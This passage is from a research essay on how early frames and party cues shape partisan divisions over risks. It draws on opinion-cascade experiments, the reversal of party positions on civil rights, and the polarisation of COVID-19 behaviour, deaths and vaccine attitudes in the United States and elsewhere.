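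An early frame's effect can survive a later reply if the attitude it produced is strong. Some people form a judgement as they read and afterwards remember the judgement better than the reasons for it. Lecheler reports that Chong and Druckman found such people slower to change their minds when a competing message arrived. Chong and Druckman similarly report in *Counter-Framing Effects* that people who are motivated to form strong opinions from an initial frame tend to defend those opinions against *counter-frames*, which are frames designed to answer an opponent's. In the invented example, someone who keeps 95% of the first effect (7.6 points) and discounts the reply by half (to 4 points) ends up 3.6 points in favour.

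The best time to speak therefore depends on the audience. The last speaker before a vote or poll has the advantage among people who barely care about a risk, while early framing matters more among people who care enough to make up their minds at once. For most catastrophic risks, the first group is much larger.

Besides strong opinions, new knowledge may make an effect last. *Fleeting, fading, or far-reaching?* (2012) proposes that a frame has persistent effects only if it durably changes what a person knows. Telling readers that an infected person can spread a virus before feeling ill may teach them something they will remember, whereas reminding them that factories provide jobs only brings a familiar idea to mind. Since most people know little about a new risk, they can learn more from early stories about it than from later ones. This is probably the best argument that early frames have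 some special influence.

None of these experiments followed people for more than a few weeks, so they can't show that a frame shapes opinion for years. In their guidance on designing duration studies, Lecheler and de Vreese describe the area as "still in development". On present evidence, a single early frame usually fades or gives way to a later one unless somebody keeps repeating it. Early information about which party said what may be the most likely to last, because it is easy to remember and later news stories keep repeating it.

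### The same statements in ten separate worlds

Each issue has only one history, so it's hard to tell whether the parties' positions could have been reversed. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, created several outcomes by asking separate groups about the same statements. They borrowed the idea from Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people on a music website could see which unfamiliar songs were popular in their own group. Some songs became hits in one group and were among the least popular in another.

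Macy and colleagues recruited 4,581 people online for two experiments, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to ten "worlds" of about 230 people. Participants judged 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers, licences for jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had used testing to choose subjects on which people had few existing views and the parties hardly differed.

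In eight of the worlds, participants answered in turn and could see which party's earlier participants had been more likely to agree with each statement. The statement appeared in blue if Democrats had been more likely to agree, red if Republicans had, and purple if the parties were level. Each answer updated what the next person in that world saw. In the other two worlds, the controls, every statement was purple and nobody learned how others had answered.

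An invented example shows how the first speaker could matter. Three Democrats (Ann, Carla and Erin) and three Republicans (Bill, Dave and Frank) all mildly favour licences for virus laboratories. Each agrees with the proposal if their own party is ahead in supporting it or if there is no sign of which party is ahead, and disagrees if the other party is ahead.

| Person | Answer if Ann speaks first | Answer if Bill speaks first |
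|---|---|---|
| Ann (Democrat) | Agree | Disagree |
| Bill (Republican) | Disagree | Agree |
| Carla (Democrat) | Agree | Disagree |
| Dave (Republican) | Disagree | Agree |
| Erin (Democrat) | Agree | Disagree |
| Frank (Republican) | Disagree | Agree |

When Ann speaks first, her answer makes licences look like a Democratic idea. Bill therefore disagrees, which makes the idea look even more Democratic to Carla and Dave. When Bill speaks first, each of the six ends up on the opposite side from before. A pollster would find a party gap of 100 points in both cases, though all six started with the same opinion.

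The outcome changes again if Ann speaks first and Bill, speaking second, ignores the signal and says what he thinks. Both parties then show 100% support, so the next person sees no party signal. In this example, one early supporter from the other party is enough to make everyone agree.

Real participants followed the signals much less strictly. In the first experiment, an opinion survey of 2,271 participants, 62% of answers matched the side of the participant's party in the worlds with signals, compared with 51% in the control worlds. That modest difference was enough to separate the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average party gap was 29 points with signals and 10 without. Among other participants, it was 21 points with signals and 8 without.

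Much of the gap in the control worlds was probably noise. Two groups of 115 people drawn at random from the same population would still differ by about 5 points on average, and smaller subgroups would differ by more. No statement produced a statistically significant party gap in either control world.

The larger gaps were also less predictable. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely to agree in some worlds and Republicans in others. For example, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character in one world while most Republicans opposed it, and these positions were reversed in four other worlds. Across all pairs of the eight worlds with signals, the party more likely to agree with a statement differed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

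Unrelated opinions also became linked. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to disagree that life will be better in 100 years (a correlation of −0.23), while in another they tended to agree (0.20). On average, the correlations between statements in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the same correlations in another. A pollster who saw only the first world might have devised a theory to explain why pessimists dislike cryptocurrencies. The link Zaller found between views on the Iraq war and views on global warming could have arisen in a similar way, although in that case the signals came from real politicians.

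### Why an early lead becomes hard to reverse

An early lead mattered partly because participants saw only which party was ahead, so a lead of 51% to 49% looked the same as one of 95% to 5%. Each new answer also changed the totals less as more people answered.

Suppose three of the first five Democrats agree with a statement, and two of the first five Republicans. If the next three people are all Republicans who agree, Republican support rises to 5 of 8 (62.5%) and overtakes Democratic support at 60%. If each of them has a 35% chance of going against the signal by agreeing, that happens about 4% of the time. If instead 33 of 50 Democrats and 17 of 50 Republicans have already agreed, reversing the signal would take 48 agreeing Republicans in a row, or fewer if some new Democrats disagreed.

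Macy and colleagues found that the party gap among the first ten people to judge a statement correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the control worlds was a weaker predictor, though the paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. The first ten people were already influencing each other, so the 0.67 reflects that influence as well as who happened to come first.

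The design encouraged people to answer as partisans. The question began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", and the colours reinforced the reminder. Some participants may have given the answer that seemed expected without adopting it as an opinion. But they never met each other or heard from a politician, either of which could have made the pressure to agree much stronger.

### Can a party take any side?

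One objection is that real parties have ideologies. A party that distrusts regulation will find it easier to oppose new safety rules than to support them, whoever speaks first. Macy and colleagues accept that strong religious, cultural and ideological commitments influence opinion on issues such as abortion. They chose statements on which such commitments would matter little, so the experiment can't show that the parties could have taken each other's positions on taxes.

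Their second experiment shows that the balance can change quickly, even on the same 20 statements. It presented the task as a game in which 2,310 participants could win $100 by predicting which party was more likely to agree. After seeing the signal, participants chose an explanation for their party's position (ideology, history or popularity), made their prediction and then gave their own opinion.

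| | Opinion survey | Prediction game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,271 | 2,310 |
| Correlation between final party gap and gap in control worlds | 0.18 or 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Correlation between final party gap and gap among first ten people | 0.67 | 0.42 |

In the game, the views people would have held without signals predicted the final sides better than the early answers did. The researchers had expected the prize to make people follow the signals more, but 38% of predictions went against the signals. They think the extra tasks made participants consider why a statement might suit one party. In real political debate, politicians and journalists often explain why a policy suits one party, so the sides on a real issue may be more predictable than those in the opinion survey.

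In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) offer a rule for when an early lead can overcome such preferences. Their marginal majority effect, *M*, is the jump in the chance that people choose an option when it moves from slightly behind to slightly ahead. If *M* is larger than *d*, the difference in appeal between the two options when neither is ahead, the less appealing option can keep an early lead indefinitely, which they call *lock-in*.

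In an invented example, Democrats are naturally 10 points more likely than Republicans to support licences for virus laboratories, and news of which party supports them more shifts the gap 20 points towards that party. If Republicans happen to lead early, the gap among new arrivals is 10 − 20 = −10. Republicans in this group are 10 points more likely to support licences, so the Republican lead persists. If Democrats were naturally 25 points more likely to support licences, the gap would be 25 − 20 = 5, and new arrivals would gradually erase the Republican lead.

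Even when lock-in is possible, it need not happen, because the more appealing option may lead from the start. For a single group choosing between two options, Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that when M exceeds *d*, the probability of lock-in is at least

2(M − *d*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + M) + 2M].

With M = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, the minimum is 0.18/1.39, or about 13%.

They tested the rule on three experiments, including the opinion survey by Macy and colleagues. M exceeded *d* for 29 questions, and the less appealing side finished ahead in at least one group on 28 of them. Where M did not exceed *d*, this happened on only five of 26 questions. One of the other experiments asked people mainly about matters of taste, such as which of two works of art they preferred. In one run with 3,500 participants, the researchers gave the less appealing option a false head start of about 110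 votes to 10, and it still lost on all seven questions.

The rule's success is less impressive for the partisan statements than for the rest. Lock-in occurred on 19 of the 20 partisan statements, but the parties had differed so little in the control worlds that deciding which one naturally favoured a statement was often close to guessing. The "wrong" party's lead in at least one of eight worlds is therefore unsurprising. The main test also used the same data to estimate M and to check for lock-in. When Gelastopoulos and colleagues used separate data for the two steps, they found moderate support for the rule.

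The third experiment used quiz questions. Narrow majorities influenced people most on geometry, which required expertise, and less on visual puzzles, which anyone could attempt by looking. That fits earlier evidence that people copy others more when they doubt their own judgement. Few voters can assess a risk such as an engineered virus for themselves, which makes it more like the geometry questions. Parties' early positions should therefore matter more for unfamiliar, technical dangers than for taxes or abortion, though nobody has tested this directly with catastrophic risks.

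### Two vaccines as a natural comparison

The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines are perhaps the closest thing in American politics to a controlled test of whether early framing lasts, because most parents heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from doctors and about the HPV vaccine from political news. A true controlled test is impossible, since it would require introducing the same vaccine in two real countries that were identical except for the first news story.

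Only the HPV vaccine became controversial, which supports the idea that the way a product reaches the public can decide whether people fight over it, but gives much less support to the idea that the groups' sides were arbitrary. The HPV vaccine protected girls against a sexually transmitted virus, which gave religious conservatives a reason of their own to be suspicious. Even if someone else had spoken first, it is hard to imagine religious conservatives championing the vaccine and liberals opposing it. In Gelastopoulos and colleagues' terms, the natural gap on compulsory HPV vaccination was probably too large to reverse, but a quieter introduction might have kept most parents from thinking about the vaccine politically.

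The comparison also can't show how long a first impression lasts, because its evidence comes from 2007 and 2008, soon after regulators approved the HPV vaccine. Doctors went on recommending the vaccine to parents, including parents who had never heard the original argument.

### Parties that exchanged positions

In some clear cases, American parties have given up positions that voters had long associated with them. The best-known account is *Issue Evolution* (1989), in which the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson describe how the parties exchanged positions on race through a long process called *issue evolution*. In their account, politicians take new and clearer positions, party activists notice, and ordinary voters follow more slowly. Some voters change their minds, others change parties, and young people enter politics knowing only the new arrangement.

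The Republican Party began as an opponent of the spread of slavery, and its association with Black Americans' rights lasted for generations. When the Senate passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, 27 of 33 Republicans voted for it, compared with 46 of 67 Democrats. But Barry Goldwater, who became the Republican candidate for president that summer, voted against the act, and Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic president, championed and signed it. Over the following decades, voters came to associate civil rights with the Democrats, and many white southerners moved to the Republicans.

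The Republicans were the first to take up the issue and held it for about a century, but they eventually lost it. Early party associations can therefore be durable without being permanent. For a risk that may cause a disaster within twenty years, though, an association that lasts thirty is effectively permanent.

This history does not suggest that the parties switched positions by chance. Democrats outside the South had been moving toward civil rights long before 1964. The party's 1948 convention adopted a civil rights programme, and some southern delegates walked out. In 1964, senators from the eleven former Confederate states voted 21 to 1 against the act, while the rest voted 72 to 6 in favour. The Senate split much more by region than by party. The Democratic coalition contained two groups with incompatible views on race, and only one could set the party's position.

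Ideology also contributed to the change. Many northern Democrats who wanted the federal government to protect workers also wanted it to protect Black citizens, while Goldwater opposed parts of the act as an excessive use of federal power. Once the parties were arguing mainly about the size of government, their new positions on civil rights fitted their other views better than the old ones had. It is still uncertain how much ideology mattered, because both parties had for decades held combinations of views that now look contradictory.

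Parties can also depart from their ideology quickly when a leader chooses to. Macy and colleagues cite Zaller's example of Richard Nixon, a Republican president who imposed wage and price controls in 1971. Although such controls conflict openly with a belief in free markets, ordinary Republicans swiftly reversed their opinion of them. Macy and colleagues also list free trade, leadership of NATO and marijuana legalisation as issues on which long-standing party positions have changed unexpectedly.

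### Chance, ideology and leaders

Ideology probably restricts which remedies for catastrophic risks a party can support more than which risks it can take seriously. A Republican campaign for a carbon tax would offend many of the party's supporters, but a campaign against engineered viruses would not if it concentrated on hostile foreign governments and border checks. A party can therefore take up almost any risk by choosing a remedy that suits it. The association between a party and a risk should last longer when everyone thinks the risk has only one remedy.

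The experiments by Macy and colleagues probably exaggerate the role of chance in deciding who speaks first. They assigned participants to worlds at random, so the first ten people in each world were ordinary Democrats and Republicans. Politicians choose whether to take up a real risk, and the first to do so tend to have beliefs, voters or donors that give them a reason to care about it. Early positions will therefore often lean the way ideology would have favoured anyway. Chance still plays some part, such as in which party holds the presidency when an epidemic begins.

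The experiments may also exaggerate how hard it is to reverse an early lead. Every participant had equal influence, so reversing an established signal would have taken many dissenters in a row. A president can send a new signal to the whole country in one speech, as Nixon did. A party gap that started by accident can therefore change direction within a few years, as the gap on AI has.

Reversals should be easier while an association is new. Over time, candidates win nominations by defending the party's position, organisations raise money from it, and people with the opposite view leave the party. A leader who changes position then risks losing the support of colleagues and donors. Climate change has reached that stage in the United States. If a party took a position on asteroid defence, it could probably reverse it quickly.

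Early frames and early party associations can also reinforce each other. A politician who attacks a safety rule as a threat to jobs gives supporters both a party cue and a reason to oppose the rule. Supporters may soon forget the wording, but the next news story about the rule will remind them which side they are on, and their leaders can supply new reasons. For advocates who test frames on the public, whether politicians from both parties are willing to repeat a message may therefore matter more than its effect on opinion a few minutes later.

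## How did pandemics become a partisan matter?

For most of this century, politicians of both parties agreed that the United States should prepare for epidemics. The Project BioShield Act of 2004, which set aside money for vaccines and drugs against biological attacks, passed the Senate by 99 votes to 0 and the House by 414 to 2. Richard Burr, a Republican senator, sponsored the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act with Democratic support, and Congress passed it in 2006. The act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that pays companies to develop medical products for emergencies. Donald Trump signed a renewal of the act in June 2019, about six months before doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed a new kind of pneumonia. When the act next came up for renewal, in September 2023, Congress let several of its provisions lapse.

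Both COVID-19 and a dispute between the parties in the House over drug shortages contributed to the lapse. But by then, the parties' voters had spent three years disagreeing about how dangerous the virus was and what to do about it.

### Swine flu and Ebola

Barack Obama was president during both the H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola outbreak of 2014, but Republican voters reacted differently to the two diseases. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) cites research showing that Republicans were less likely to get the H1N1 vaccine, particularly if they followed right-wing media closely, but more worried than Democrats about Ebola. The two findings are not strictly comparable, because people can decline a vaccine and still worry about the disease. These reactions had little to do with how many Americans died. H1N1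 killed about 12,000 people in the United States in its first year, and Ebola killed two.

Distrust of Obama's administration could explain both, since people who distrust a government have reason to refuse the vaccine it recommends and to fear that it will fail to keep a virus out. In 2006, when George W. Bush was president and the worry was bird flu, Republicans were more confident than Democrats that the federal government could cope.

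The remedies could also explain the difference. The main measure against H1N1 was a federal vaccination campaign, whereas Republican politicians wanted to stop travellers from West Africa from bringing in Ebola. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* describes research in which the politicisation of Ebola made conservatives' attitudes toward immigrants more negative. There was a similar link between disease and immigration in the Zika experiment, where a story about illegal immigration made hierarchical individualists more afraid of the virus.

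Neither outbreak seems to have left much of a gap between the parties. In 2019, Pew found that 86% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans thought children should have to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school.

### What leaders said, and when voters divided

COVID-19 could have worried Republicans more than Democrats, as Ebola had. It came from China, which many Republicans already saw as a rival, and Trump restricted travel from there at the end of January 2020. But he was also seeking re-election that year and wanted to protect the economy. Gadarian and her coauthors recount that his administration was comparing the virus to seasonal flu as early as January and insisting that it was under control.

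Members of Congress also divided by party. *Elusive consensus* (Green, Edgerton and colleagues, 2020) studied the messages they sent to the public early in the crisis. According to the summary in *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*, Democrats were more likely to tweet about American workers and threats to public health, while Republicans were more likely to tweet about China, businesses and reopening the economy. The researchers could identify the author's party from a tweet's content alone 76% of the time.

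Random guessing would be right half the time, and always naming the party that tweets more would do somewhat better, so the division was clear but far from complete. The measure also captures differences in emphasis, which need not be disagreements, since a senator can blame China for a disease without denying that it is deadly.

The public had divided by the third week of March. Gadarian and her coauthors surveyed 3,000 American adults from 20 to 23 March 2020, a week after Trump declared a national emergency. The table shows what people said they had done in response to the virus. Each comparison controls for age, gender, race, marital status, income, education, state and how urban their county was, except for the trait being compared.

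| Behaviour | All respondents (%) | Democrats minus Republicans (points) | $150,000 income minus $50,000 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washed hands more | 85.5 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Avoided gatherings | 77.2 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Avoided contact with others | 66.0 | 17.3 | 7.8 |
| Sought information on COVID-19 | 54.6 | 19.3 | 0.2 |
| Bought hand sanitiser | 40.7 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Self-quarantined | 35.7 | 11.8 | 2.4 |
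| Changed travel plans | 32.9 | 6.3 | 14.9 |
| Visited a doctor | 4.7 | −0.5 | −1.2 |

Party made a clear difference to everything except visits to the doctor, while income made a clear difference only to travel plans. Accounting for people's news habits, local policies and local deaths did not consistently remove the party differences. Still, large majorities of all respondents were washing their hands more and avoiding gatherings, so at this stage supporters of both parties were being careful, one group slightly less than the other.

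The parties also agreed on several policies. Gadarian and her coauthors found no party difference over restricting domestic travel, supporting firms or letting state governments lead the public health response. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* notes broad public agreement on restricting international travel, closing schools and cancelling large events.

By May the gap was large on some questions. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* cites two polls from that month. In one, 97% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were significantly worried about the virus. In the other, 92% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately. Their questions differed from those in the March survey, so the results can't show how fast the gap grew. *Partisan Pandemic* (2020) provides better evidence of change over time, using about 1.1 million survey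 responses collected daily from 4 April to 10 September. It found that the effect of partisanship on people's willingness to stay at home increased over that period, especially among Republicans.

Leaders began to play down the virus before the March survey, which fits the idea that voters took their cues from them. But people who already disliked restrictions might have doubted the danger anyway, and people's earlier hostility toward the other party predicted their attitudes to the pandemic. *Polarization and public health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) cites three studies that come closer to isolating an effect of messages, by comparing people whose exposure to particular news sources was close to random. Exposure to sources that called the virus less risky led people to practise less social distancing.

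### Did people behave as differently as they said?

Survey answers about hand-washing are easy to fake. Democrats might exaggerate their caution to show which side they are on, and Republicans might understate theirs. Allcott and his coauthors therefore used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other public places between 27 January and 12 July 2020.

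They ranked counties by Trump's share of the vote in 2016 and compared one at the 90th percentile with one at the 10th. After allowing for local policies, population density, cases, deaths, weather and the economy, the more Republican county had 11.5% more visits in the week of 6 April and 15.2% more in the week of 11 May. Using the same method, they found no such gap in the same months of 2019, so the 2020 gap did not arise just because people in Republican counties always go out more.

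Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) also found that Republican counties had reduced their movement less than Democratic ones, and that the difference grew between March and May. However, Johns Hopkins' *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, a review of that study, advises caution because both partisanship and distancing are hard to measure. County data also don't record each visitor's party. If a county that is 70% Republican has more visits than one that is 30% Republican, the extra visitors could all be Democrats.

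Allcott and his coauthors dealt with this partly by surveying 2,000 people in early April. Democrats expected a worse pandemic than Republicans did and reported cutting their contacts more, even within the same county. About half the participants could earn money for accurately predicting the number of new cases in April. In earlier research on other subjects, such payments had shrunk party gaps considerably, which suggests that some partisans cheer for their side by giving answers they don't quite believe. Here the payment made no detectable difference, so Republicans and Democrats seem to have really expected different things.

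As Allcott and his coauthors point out, people can have good reason to distance less than others if they can't work from home, live where few people are infected or are unlikely to become seriously ill. But if two otherwise similar people behave differently only because they believe different things about the virus, the same total amount of distancing places a greater burden on society than it needs to. Suppose that giving up *n* trips a week causes a person *n*² units of inconvenience, because each further trip is harder to do without. If two neighbours each give up five trips, the total inconvenience is 25 + 25 = 50. If one is frightened and gives up seven, while the other is unworried and gives up three, they still give up ten trips between them, but the total inconvenience is 49 + 9 = 58.

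The gap also outlasted the confusion of the first weeks. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021. The parties did not converge, even among people at higher risk of dying from the disease. This fits poorly with the theory of identity-protective cognition, which implies that people will care more about accuracy when a mistake could kill them. Perhaps they did care but trusted sources that said the danger was small, a possibility that Druckman and McGrath's account of motivated reasoning allows for.

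Even so, Republicans and Democrats differed much less in their behaviour than in their stated fears. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* used a survey of contacts, mask-wearing and vaccination from the first 13 months of the pandemic. Republicans reported an average of 6.6 contacts a day and Democrats 5.3. Among people who had contacts, 54.8% of Republicans wore masks, compared with 65.6% of Democrats. Independents, at 53.8%, were no more likely to wear them than Republicans. The 11-point gap in mask-wearing between Republicans and Democrats is much smaller than the 58-point gap in worry, perhaps because shops and employers required everyone to wear masks.

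### Deaths before and after the vaccines

It is harder to show that party affected who died, because American death certificates don't record party affiliation. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio from 2018 to 2021 to the states' 2017 voter files. Because the files predate the pandemic, it could not have influenced which party people were registered with in the data.

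The study measured *excess deaths*, meaning deaths above the number expected from 2018 and 2019 data. A group with 1,200 deaths in a period when 1,000 were expected has an excess death rate of 20%. Wallace and his coauthors estimated the expected number separately by county, party and age group. All adults in both states could get a vaccine from April 2021.

| Period | Republican excess death rate (%) | Democratic excess death rate (%) | Adjusted difference (points, with 95% interval) |
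|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4 | 18.8 | −0.9 (−2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8 | 18.1 | 7.7 (6.0 to 9.3) |

The 7.7-point difference is a share of expected deaths, not of the population. For every 1,000 deaths expected from an ordinary year's pattern in each group, there were about 258 extra among Republicans and 181 among Democrats, so the Republican excess was about 43% larger.

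The timing of the gap in deaths is the most persuasive evidence that differences in vaccination contributed to it. If Republicans had simply been in poorer health or less likely to have insurance, they should have died at higher rates in the first year as well. Vaccines became widely available in the spring of 2021, and in the survey on contacts and masks that May, 74.0% of Democrats and 57.1% of Republicans said they had been vaccinated. The gap in deaths was also larger in counties with lower vaccination rates, and minimal in those with the highest.

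But Wallace and his coauthors did not know which of the dead had been vaccinated, or what they had died of. Their records covered about 83.5% of American deaths, and the missing deaths could be split unevenly between the parties. Some risk that mattered little in 2020 might also have mattered more once the Delta variant arrived. The gap was mainly in Ohio, with no statistically significant difference in Florida over the whole pandemic. That might be because the two states identify partisans differently. Florida voters register with a party, while the study counted Ohioans as partisans if they had recently voted in a party's primary, and primary voters are probably more committed. Republicans had higher excess death rates in two of the four age groups, but Democrats had the higher rate among people aged 65 to 74.

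The estimates also depend heavily on how researchers calculate expected deaths. An earlier version, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap at 1.6 percentage points before vaccines were widely available and 10.4 points afterwards. It described the later gap as 153% of the Democratic excess death rate, which implies a Democratic rate of about 7%, far below the 18.1% in the published paper. In both versions, the gap widened after vaccines became widely available, but the exact size of the increase is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

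These results seem to conflict with county-level studies, some of which found a party difference before there were any vaccines. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* divided the pandemic's first year into three periods. The virus first hit Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. From May to September 2020, it hit hardest in Republican counties with large Hispanic and Black populations. From October to February, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning ones, even after allowing for several kinds of social vulnerability.

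Both findings can be true because a virus passes between neighbours regardless of party. In a county where few people take precautions, careful Democrats get infected too, so the county does badly with little gap between the parties. A vaccine mainly protects the vaccinated person against severe illness, so differences in vaccination between the parties lead to differences in their death rates.

*Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* found no significant relationship between a state's death rate and its governor's party. Five of the ten states with the lowest standardised death rates had Republican governors, including Ohio. However, states that gave Trump a larger share of their votes in 2020 had more infections and deaths. Voters' behaviour seems to have mattered more than the governor's party, although governors of the same party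 also chose very different policies.

Some of the difference in health may also predate the pandemic. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that ideology became more predictive of health during the 2010s, although its relationship with mortality became consistently significant only after 2020. Differences in vaccination are the most likely main cause of the gap in deaths in 2021, but these studies can't show how much smaller the gap would have been if supporters of both parties had been vaccinated at the same rate.

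### Canada's consensus and an experiment in seven countries

If the virus itself divided people by party, it should have done so in similar countries. Canada is a useful comparison because many people there follow American news and the main parties are also well to the left and right of each other. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of the three largest national parties in Parliament. All three parties promoted distancing and hygiene in roughly equal proportions, and no tweet called concern about the virus exaggerated.

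Voters from different parties also agreed. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April 2020, supporters of the Liberals, Conservatives and New Democrats did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they practised social distancing, once the researchers allowed for ideology and other traits. People in more Conservative towns also did not search Google for the coronavirus less than people elsewhere.

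Ideology still mattered. On a scale of seriousness from 0 to 1, the researchers predicted a score of 0.87 for a consistently left-wing Canadian and 0.71 for a consistently right-wing one. Controlling for ideology could therefore hide part of a gap between the parties' voters, though the researchers describe the differences as very small even without those controls. The ideological difference also means that a Canadian party that wanted a partisan dispute would have had a basis for one.

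Zaller's model would predict this when leaders of every party issue the same warning. But Canada differed from the United States in many other ways, and Merkley and his coauthors studied only the first weeks of the pandemic. The party leaders' consensus did not last. In the 2021 election, the small People's Party campaigned against vaccine mandates and won about 5% of the vote, and in early 2022 several Conservative politicians supported the truckers who occupied central Ottawa to protest such mandates.

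An experiment in August 2020 tested the effect of leaders more directly. For *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (2022), Flores, Cole and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read one of two plans. One prioritised low case numbers and included an 18-month lockdown, while the other stressed economic recovery, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown. The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization (WHO). The politicians named included Trump and Joe Biden in the United States, and Jair Bolsonaro and Fernando Haddad in Brazil, according to CU Boulder's *When it comes to managing COVID, people place party over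 policy*.

In all seven countries, liberals and conservatives liked a plan more when their own side proposed it. Plans from experts or from both sides together had wider support than plans from one side. Swedes, Italians and Brazilians were at least as divided by these cues as Americans, and the British were less divided. A follow-up with 2,463 of the American participants found similar effects for two plans to share vaccines with other countries.

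People's feelings about the proposers explain only a little of this. Flores and her coauthors measured warmth toward the proposer and support for the plan, both on scales from −3 to 3. Each extra point of warmth went with 0.20 points more support, so someone with the warmest feelings would be only 1.2 points more supportive than someone with the coldest. This is a correlation, since the experiment did not change how people felt about politicians.

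Canada was not one of the seven countries, but the two studies are consistent. People in many democracies will split over a pandemic if their leaders do, and in the spring of 2020 Canadian leaders didn't. American leaders did, and the president played down the danger. Brazilian leaders also split, and President Bolsonaro dismissed the severity of the virus. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found that municipalities with a larger vote for Bolsonaro had higher peaks of excess deaths. But these municipalities also differed from the others in ways besides politics, which could account for some of the difference in deaths.

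There is otherwise little evidence from outside rich democracies. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, found only nine eligible studies, four from the United States and the rest from Europe. All nine were cross-sectional, so none followed the same people as their country became more or less divided.

### How the vaccine changed sides

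Leaders' cues explain the partisan divide in the first months of the pandemic better than they explain the divide over the vaccine, which began as a Republican achievement. Trump's administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to pay for vaccine development and manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* examined 14,519 tweets that state and federal legislators sent between February and December 2020. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to write about the success of Warp Speed, using words such as "innovation" and "record time".

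That autumn, some Democratic politicians said they would not trust Trump's word that a vaccine was safe. According to Pew, the share of Democrats who would probably or definitely get a vaccine fell from 79% in May to 58% in September. Among Republicans it fell from 65% to 44%. The gap was 14 points in both months, so Republicans were already more reluctant than Democrats even though the vaccine was Trump's project.

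The most likely reason is that Trump praised the vaccine but had also spent much of the year telling people that the disease was not very dangerous, and someone who isn't afraid of a disease has little reason to take a new vaccine for it. Once Biden took office and his administration began to require vaccination for many workers, refusing it also became a way to oppose a Democratic president.

Distrust of the party in power can't explain everything that followed. It would account for Republicans refusing a vaccine from Biden's government, as some had refused one from Obama's. But if it were the whole explanation, Republicans would also have become the more frightened party in 2021, as they had been over Ebola. Instead, the attitudes of 2020 persisted after the change of president.

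Republican leaders might still have raised vaccination rates if more of them had tried. A 2021 study by Pink and colleagues, cited by Wallace and his coauthors, found that cues from party leaders increased Republicans' intention to get the vaccine.

### From COVID-19 to measles, mRNA and science

The division has since spread to vaccines unrelated to COVID-19. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who thought schoolchildren should be required to get the MMR vaccine fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, while the Democratic share went from 86% to 85%. The party gap grew from 7 points to 28, entirely because Republicans changed their views. On climate change, by contrast, much of the growth in the gap had come from Democrats changing theirs.

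Republicans may have turned against mandates more than against the vaccine. The school question asks about a mandate, and many people had just lived through arguments about mandates. In 2023, 88% of Americans told Pew that the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks, the same share as before the pandemic. But Gallup found that the share of Republicans who called childhood vaccination "extremely important" fell from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 67% to 63%. Some of the Republicans who didn't choose "extremely important" probably still think vaccination is important, but the change went beyond a dislike of mandates.

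Trust in scientists followed a similar path, though the divide was older. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* cites research by Gauchat showing that conservatives' trust in science declined steadily between 1974 and 2010, while that of liberals and moderates stayed fairly stable. According to *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, the gap widened at the start of the pandemic because Democrats became more confident in medical scientists and Republicans did not. Republicans' confidence fell later. In April 2020, roughly 85% of them told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, but 65% said so in the more recent survey. The Democratic share was about 90% both times.

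Politicians then turned some of these attitudes into policy. In February 2025 the Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former Democrat and longtime critic of vaccines, as Trump's health secretary by 52 votes to 48. Every Democrat and one Republican opposed him. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. In January 2026 his department cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating every child. Medical organisations challenged the change in court.

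State vaccine policy also began to split along party lines. Florida's Republican administration announced in September 2025 that it wanted to end all school vaccine requirements, while the Democratic governors of California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice. The HPV vaccine had once been unusual in dividing the parties, but now the whole childhood schedule was in dispute.

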